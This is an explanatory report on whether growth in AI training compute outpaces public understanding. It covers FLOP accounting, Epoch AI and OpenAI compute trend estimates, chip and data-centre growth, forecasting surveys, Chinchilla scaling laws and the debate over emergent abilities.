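# Is AI progress from growing computing power outpacing public understanding, and how is the gap measured?

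## What is being compared, and in what units

Since about 2010, the developers of leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems have increased the computing power they use for training several-fold every year. Some people in the field think the public has not grasped the consequences. In *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time*, Suleyman (2026), the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argues that human intuition evolved for "a linear world", where a two-hour walk covers twice the ground of a one-hour walk, and fails with exponential growth. In the same month, the software developer Willison (2026) passed on a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability".

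Claims like these combine three separate questions: whether the capability of AI systems is accelerating, whether computing power is the cause, and whether public understanding is falling further behind. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. For example, capability could accelerate for reasons that have little to do with computing power, and people could be badly wrong about AI today yet less wrong than they were two years ago.

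### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that people also use the word for the chips themselves and for their speed. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers.

FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while FLOPS (FLOP per second) measures speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states over AI, treats the first as a stock and the second as a flow, like litres and litres per minute. A machine that runs at one petaFLOPS, or 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, one for each second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 3,000 years. The largest runs have probably passed that size, according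 to Bengio and colleagues, and developers finish them in weeks or months by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in parallel. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that face additional requirements, as GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes.

Even people who know the field well sometimes confuse units. Suleyman writes that the "training data" behind leading models grew a trillion-fold, from roughly 10¹⁴ to over 10²⁶ flops, but flops measure computation, not data. Training datasets have grown more slowly, by about 2.5× a year according to Bengio and colleagues, compared with about 5× for the compute used in the largest training runs.

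Training compute is all the calculation that goes into producing a model. The largest share goes on pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Inference compute is the calculation a finished model does each time it answers a question or does a task. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering, use more inference compute than models that answer straight away.

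Developers can, to a limited extent, trade training compute for inference compute. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated that ten to a hundred times more inference compute could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a later comparison, based on scoring 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), while the larger models needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14 to 1, which fits the earlier estimate.

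Training and inference also seem to use similar amounts of computing in total, by a rough estimate in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI systems and how they perform. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. A language model of the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and each took about three times as much computing as a token at inference, so training was equivalent to generating about 30 trillion tokens. A chart of training compute therefore leaves out a large part of the computing behind what users see.

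### Why more compute has tended to give better models

An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, software runs the model on an example, compares its output with the right one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment takes more arithmetic when there are more weights, and the total also grows with the number of examples. So a developer with more computing power can train a larger model, use more examples, or both. A larger model can capture finer patterns, and training on more examples makes it less dependent on chance features of any one sample. Bengio and colleagues report that larger models trained on larger datasets have done better across a wide range of tasks.

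More training compute does not always mean a more capable model. GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on many tests, though it probably took less compute to train. The improvement came from algorithmic efficiency, which means needing less compute to reach a given level of performance. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of two to six each year. Because compute, data and methods have all improved over the same years, a chart of compute and capability rising together cannot show how much of the rise in capability was caused by compute.

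### Fast growth and acceleration

A quantity that starts at 1 and grows 5× a year has a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 5, or about 5.2 months. The doubling time is the same in the fourth year as in the first. The middle column below shows this quantity, and the right-hand column shows one that starts out the same and then changes pace.

| Year | 5× every year | 5× a year until year 2, then 25× a year |
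|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 | 625 |
| 4 | 625 | 15,625 |

In plain amounts, the yearly gains in the middle column grow from 4 to 20 to 100 to 500, which people might call accelerating in everyday speech. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, every year adds the same step of about 0.7 orders of magnitude (powers of ten), so the graph is a straight line. The sense of acceleration that matters for the argument about AI is a rise in the rate of progress on a stated scale, and the middle column shows no such rise on a logarithmic scale.

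Growth in the right-hand column does accelerate. After year 2 the doubling time halves to 2.6 months, the yearly step rises from 0.7 to 1.4 orders of magnitude, and the line on the logarithmic graph bends upward. Halving a doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes a real example. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that models can complete, and the doubling time of that length appeared to fall from 7 months to about 3.5. Yearly growth went from roughly 3.3× to more than 10×, "twice as fast in log space". The post also warns that the tasks cover only coding, which developers focus on.

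The 5× in the example is close to the real rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of the most advanced language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, put recent growth at 4–5× a year and found that the longer trend had held. Suleyman's trillion-fold increase over the 16 years from 2010 to 2026 works out at about 5.6× a year. Steady growth at that rate can produce such an increase without any acceleration.

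A quantity can also grow fast while its growth rate falls. By Epoch AI's count, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Its doubling time rose from under five months to nine.

Anyone who claims acceleration therefore has to name the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took the logarithm of METR's task lengths, then compared how well a straight line and various steeper curves predicted later results. On that scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line and counts as no acceleration. The paper did not transform scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score per model. On that index, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. This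 is acceleration in index points, but a point near the top of the index may not represent as much ability as a point near the bottom.

These figures complicate the simple explanation that growth in training compute alone drove the acceleration. If training compute grew at a constant rate while the index sped up, either something else contributed or each step in training compute began to produce a larger gain. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which arrived along with greater inference compute and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

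### Four meanings of "public understanding"

Public understanding is harder to put into units because the phrase covers at least four things, and a survey that measures one may miss the others.

The first is knowledge of what AI systems do now. Questions about this have right answers, though the answers go out of date quickly. Willison observed in April 2026 that ChatGPT's voice mode, when asked, gives April 2024 as the end of its knowledge, so it is a much older and weaker model than many people would guess. At the time, OpenAI's most expensive Codex model, a programming tool, could work on a job for an hour at a stretch. Someone who has used only the voice mode may have an accurate picture of a system that is two years out of date. This makes Karpathy's growing gap plausible, but his remark is an impression, with no measurement to support it. Some people also overrate AI. Bengio and colleagues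 describe software developers who believed that AI was making them more productive when it slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex coding tasks.

Researchers can also measure people's forecasts of what AI will do, by asking for a date or a probability that they can check later. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60%.

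Forecasting AI's effects on society, such as those on jobs, energy use or the pace of science, also requires knowing how quickly institutions will adopt the technology. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI that matches doctors' diagnoses in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely. Someone could therefore predict the AI's diagnostic skill exactly and still be wrong by years about when hospitals will widely use it.

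Concern, meaning how worried people are, has no correct level that a researcher could look up. Two people who agree on every fact and forecast may worry to different degrees because they care about different things, or because one of them stands to lose a job.

Suppose a nurse tried a free chatbot twice, some time ago. She underestimates what AI can do now, wrongly believing that it can't handle a long calculation. She is right to expect that her hospital will adopt it slowly, and she worries about it a good deal. A programmer who hands work to AI every day knows far better than she does what it can do, but he overestimates how soon it will affect society, confidently expecting every clinic to run on it by next year. If the nurse's worry grew, that alone wouldn't show that she had learned anything.

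### What would show that the gap is widening

If most people in a survey underrate what AI can do, there is a gap on the day of the survey. To show that the gap is widening, researchers have to ask the public the same question on at least two dates and compare the answers each time with a measure of AI's abilities in the same units. If the question's wording or the kind of people who answer changes between surveys, the apparent widening may come from that change.

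The choice of units matters as much here as it does for acceleration. Suppose the public is always exactly one year out of date. In the middle column of the table, people would then think the figure is 5 in year 2, when it is 25, and 25 in year 3, when it is 125. The gap grows from 20 to 100 when measured as a difference, but it stays the same when measured as a ratio (a factor of five) or as a delay (one year).

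In the right-hand column, the public's error grows from a factor of 5 in year 2 to a factor of 25 in year 3, when people believe the figure is 25 and it is actually 625. People learn with the same delay as before, but the error grows because the quantity they are trying to follow is growing faster. To keep the error at a factor of 5, they would have to cut their delay to six months. Acceleration can therefore widen the gap even if people learn as quickly as before. Whether it has done so depends on how the delay has changed, and only repeated questions to the public can show that.

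Public forecasts may be compared with what actually happened, a trend, or expert opinion. Outcomes are the best of these, but they arrive late, so nobody can score a forecast for 2040 today. A trend is available at once, but using it requires choosing a line and assuming it will continue. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* gives three lines for the same subject: the original 7-month doubling, the newer 3.5-month doubling, and a return from the faster pace to the slower one by the end of 2026. A public forecast could lag behind one of these lines and run ahead of another.

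Studies rely on experts because experts can answer any question on the day it is asked, but they can be wrong. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the public's median moves towards the experts' median, the gap narrows, but both may have moved away from the truth.

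Most studies use three groups: experts, superforecasters and the public. Experts work on AI or study it. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, whatever the topic, and need no special knowledge of AI. Including them helps to separate skill at forecasting from knowledge of the subject, and their estimates can differ considerably from the experts'. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, so whether a member of the public who said 12% is behind depends on which group is used for comparison.

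In these studies, "the public" means a sample of ordinary adults. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that collects forecasts over three years from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its early results showed that AI industry leaders were far more optimistic than either the experts or the public. Comparing the public with industry leaders would therefore produce a much larger gap than comparing the public with the expert panel.

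## Records of the computing power used for AI

Any claim that the public has fallen behind the growth of computing power depends on knowing how fast that power has grown. Researchers have reconstructed the computing power used to train individual models as far back as the 1950s. Papers often omit this information, so many of the figures are estimates. The estimates are least reliable for the newest models, which matter most to any claim that growth is accelerating.

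### Estimating a single training run

One method estimates training compute by counting arithmetic operations. For each training token, each of a language model's parameters (weights) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 floating-point operations (FLOP). The software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula uses only their active parameters.

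The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach in practice. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical of large runs.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* (also titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*) applied both methods to several systems, including AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's developers passed 1.2 million images through the network 90 times, and each image took about 0.75 billion paired multiplications and additions per pass. Multiplying by 2 for the pairs and by 3 for the forward and backward work (the same factor of 6 as before) gives just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. For the hardware method, two graphics chips, each with a peak speed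 of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second, ran for about five and a half days. At an assumed utilisation of 33%, that is also about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's own figures for the two methods differ by 7%.

Such close agreement depends on a paper that gives all the details. For example, chips run faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, so an estimate can be off by a factor of four if the format is unknown. Epoch AI therefore grades its entries. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 31. The GPT-4 entry is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. When compute grows 5× a year, a factor-of-3 error equals eight months of growth, and a factor-of-31 error equals more than two years.

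For some models, even the hardware is unknown, so Epoch AI estimates their compute from their test scores. It fits curves of test scores against compute for models whose compute is public, then finds the amount that would match the new model's scores. Studies of how compute affects test scores have to exclude these estimates to avoid circular reasoning.

### The series since the 1950s

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the computing power used for the most prominent AI results had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that computing power had doubled about every two years before 2012. This is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

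Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the original analysis with 123 milestone systems instead of 15. They also found a break in the trend around 2010, but their estimate of growth after that was much lower than the original one. They put "large-scale" models from late 2015 onward in a separate group, because large companies trained these with far more compute than was usual at the time.

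| Estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prominent results | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 10× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
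| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

The 2018 estimate showed faster growth mainly because of the years it covered. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their own data to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, which ended in December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI had not miscalculated. Near the end of that period, a few projects spent far more than earlier ones had. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, cost an estimated $35 million, while GPT-3, three years later, cost perhaps $4.6 million. A trend line that runs from ordinary models at the start of the period to projects like AlphaGo Zero at the end is very steep.

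The computing power used in the largest AI training runs did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, it would have grown about 1,500-fold in the three years after AlphaGo Zero in 2017. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Sevilla and colleagues favor the explanation that the difference comes from mixing two groups with separate trends, but they allow that a single trend may have slowed down. Mixing can't be the whole explanation, because the computing power used for even the regular-scale models doubled every 4.5 months in those years, although with only 24 models the 95% interval runs from 3.2 to 7.8 months. They also picked out the large-scale group by eye and set the statistical threshold afterwards, and they say they are not confident in the division.

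Epoch AI's current series avoids that problem by tracking the five language models with the most training compute at any time. It shows training compute growing 5× a year (90% interval 4× to 6×), or about 10,000-fold since 2020.

### The missing figures for recent models

Developers of closed models, which keep weights and technical details private, no longer publish the information needed to estimate training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that there is little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a ninefold range, based on a remark by its developer, Anthropic, that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is speculative. It starts from a guess that an earlier Claude model used about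 as much training compute as GPT-4, whose own figure is also speculative.

By Epoch AI's count, the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and was still the largest known run in spring 2026, though larger runs may have gone unreported. In March 2026 the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 690,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual standard of comparison for AI hardware. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak in a common training format. Half the site, running for three months at 40% utilisation, would have carried out about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4. The hardware for such a run therefore existed, but this estimate is a limit on what a 2026 model could have used, and developers have reasons to use less.

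GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this kind of drop to companies putting much of their compute into experiments, to find the best training recipe before they commit to a long and costly run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the same reason. Grok 4, by contrast, was trained on more data than any earlier model, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Most of that went to research and experiments, which are left out of any series that counts only final training runs.

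The gaps could bias the trend in either direction. True growth is faster than the graph shows if large runs have gone unrecorded, but extending the 5× line into 2026 will give too high an estimate if developers have moved compute from final runs to experiments.

### Whether growth in compute is speeding up

Growth in the computing power used for training sped up once, around 2010, when the doubling time fell from nearly two years to about six months. The training records since then are too uncertain to show whether the pace has changed again. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. The low end matches the pace of the decades before 2010 and the high end matches the pace OpenAI reported in 2018, so even a large speedup or slowdown could go undetected.

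Chip sales provide a check on the growth of AI computing power that does not depend on what developers disclose about their models. Growth in those sales slowed from 6× in 2023 to 2.5× a year in the figures Epoch AI updated in November 2026, but the 2023 rate was an unusual peak, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The total computing power of installed Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3× a year since 2019, so the present rate looks more like a return to normal.

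Growth in computing power may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant. It suspects a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin line by July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the computing power of shipments of the chips that Broadcom makes with Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. This is only one quarter of data from one supplier, but it is some evidence against a general slowdown.

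Data centres have grown faster than chip sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months, their hardware cost every year and their power needs every 13 months. A later study found that the record computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This might be a mild acceleration, though the two studies measure different things and the later one covers about two years. In November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips.

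Known construction plans fall short of the seven-month pace. At that pace, the record would reach 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, but the largest site on Epoch AI's list for that month, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a site large enough to reach 6 million should already be under construction. Such a site may be missing from the list, or companies may add chips to existing sites faster than they have announced.

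None of these records shows compute growth speeding up the way growth in Epoch AI's capability index did in 2024. Compute could still have risen faster in the closed models whose figures are missing, or in the work developers do outside final training runs.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute has grown about twice as fast as the supply of chips, mainly because developers have trained models for longer. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute since 2018 using data on 63 frontier models.

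| Source of growth | Growth per year (10th–90th percentile) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in parallel | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | about 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | about 27% |

The three growth rates multiply together, so each one's share of total growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. Their product is about 3.6× a year, somewhat below the directly measured 4.2×, because many models are missing at least one of the figures. Better utilisation added perhaps 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had the data needed for this estimate. Among the very largest models, the number of chips mattered more.

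Using more and faster chips increased the computing power of frontier developers' training hardware by 2.4× a year, almost exactly the growth rate of Nvidia's installed base. Their hardware therefore grew roughly as fast as the world's supply over this period, and the rest of the growth in their training compute came from training models for longer.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had risen 2.4× a year since 2016, with most of the money going to chips and staff. Epoch AI now puts the increase at 3.5× a year. This roughly matches the other trends. Performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, so if training compute grows 5× a year, spending must grow about 3.4× (5 ÷ 1.49). Price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly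 doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

### Limits on longer runs, power and money

Longer runs can't supply a third of the growth indefinitely. If a developer plans to release a model on a fixed date, starting training earlier allows more calculation but ties the run to older chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve 1.35× a year per dollar and algorithms 3×, so each year's delay in starting multiplies the rate of useful work by 4.05. The useful work in a run of T years is then proportional to T ÷ 4.05ᵀ, which is greatest when T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years (8.6 months).

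Frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and on that trend they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop lengthening, growth in training compute would slow from 5× to about 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4), unless developers make up the difference with more chips. The limit is not strict, however, because by the same formula a year-long run achieves only about 6% less than the ideal, and a developer who can add new chips or adopt better methods partway through loses even less.

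Electricity sets a looser limit. Epoch AI earlier projected that a network of data centres across the United States could support training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030. If training compute grows 5× a year for five years from Grok 4, a mid-2025 model, it will reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, near the top of that range. The trend could therefore last until 2030, but only if the power supply is close to the most favourable case. Developers willing to pay for new power stations and plan three to five years ahead could go further.

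In mid-2026, the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even so, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's building programme that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expanding AI computing power.

### The leading developers' share of the world's compute

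A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of chips as long as the developer can rent chips from others. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI) together probably used less than half. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, open models and systems such as those that choose posts for a social media feed.

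Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later gave a figure for each. OpenAI had the highest estimate, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but its interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million overlaps widely with Google DeepMind's. The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the world total if 16 million were in operation. Epoch AI's total of 16 million assumes three months between a chip's sale and its first use. If installation takes six months, the total falls to about 12 million and the share rises to about half.

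OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more with each watt, so its computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold in two years, or roughly 4× a year. By comparison, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Anthropic's computing power was probably growing faster than OpenAI's. Its spending on compute has been rising 4× a year, compared with 3× at OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

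The leaders' computing power can't keep growing faster than everyone else's for long. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they have little share left to gain and can grow only as fast as the world produces chips.

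Sustaining 4× annual growth at that point would require the whole industry to grow 4× a year. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate of 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7× a year. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and two years of such growth from that level would take it past $7 trillion, more than 6% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even without that speedup, it does not expect progress to stop, since flat spending would still add better chips to the stock every year.

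## What scaling laws say added compute buys

A fivefold yearly rise in training compute doesn't show how much better the models get. The closest thing to a theory of that improvement is the scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute, size and data. Researchers fit the formula to the results of many training runs.

The error here is in predicting text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Lower is better, since a loss of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the right token and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text held out of training.

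### The formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss L followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
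- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is the training compute in petaFLOPS-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each), spent in the best proportions

The exponents matter most. The large constants depend on how the software cuts text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95), and using ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curves must flatten eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly.

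Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the flattening into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can be certain of the next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the terms shrink as N and D grow.

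A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text, because training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan's team using the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for how strongly each example adjusts the weights) for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

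The rule has held up better than the numbers first published with it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made the fit worse. The new values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. They imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the original values implied about 70.

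### What each tenfold increase removes

Suppose a developer has 10²⁴ FLOP and trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Then 6 × N × 20N = 10²⁴, so the model has about 91 billion parameters and is trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. With the values from Besiroglu and colleagues, the penalty is 0.074 for limited size and 0.068 for limited data. Adding both to E gives a loss of 1.960. The table below repeats the calculation for other budgets.

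| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9 billion | 0.18 trillion | 2.141 | |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2.032 | 0.109 |
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.960 | 0.072 |
| 10²⁵ | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10²⁶ | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.880 | 0.032 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that still lies above E, so the absolute gain keeps shrinking. The last tenfold increase in the table uses a thousand times as much compute as the first and reduces the loss by less than a third as much. Over the whole table, a ten-thousandfold increase raises the typical probability of the right token from 11.8% to 15.3%, and the ceiling is 16.2%.

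The bottom rows extrapolate well beyond the models used for the fit. The standard error of E is 0.03, about half of the 0.063 by which predicted loss exceeds E at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how much further loss can fall. Researchers also do not know why loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). The law has held so far, but there is no agreed theory of where it would stop holding.

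### Steady error and sudden abilities

A language model's loss matters less to users than whether it can add up a column of figures or find a bug, and success at such tasks has sometimes come abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models' scores on a set of simple arithmetic problems stayed close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training, then rose sharply. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP clearly did.

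One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used more training compute (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), later passed. Experts who had studied the failure closely had not foreseen that more scale would be enough.

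Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-token answer and the scorer gives credit only if every token is right. If the loss per token is ℓ, the chance that one token is right is e^−ℓ, and the chance that all ten are right is that number to the tenth power. In the table below, the loss on the answer halves with each row.

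| Loss per token | One token right | Average tokens wrong out of ten | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 8.6 | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 37% | 6.3 | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 2.2 | 8% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 0.0625 | 94% | 0.6 | 54% |

Judged by the number of wrong tokens, the model improves at every step. Judged by complete answers, it appears useless for three rows and then takes off. A test of 100 questions would probably show zero for all three. (The calculation treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is untrue.)

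They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the number of wrong tokens in each answer, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict marking but used more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model rates the correct option highest.

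Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six emergent tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, but they argued that a lack of partial credit couldn't explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, which have no partly right answers. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues objected to the smooth measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used for multiple choice. This measure, the Brier score, penalises the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer. A model that puts 70% on option A whatever the question gets a worse Brier score than one that always puts 25% on each of four options. The score can therefore improve even if the model hasn't learned to connect questions with answers.

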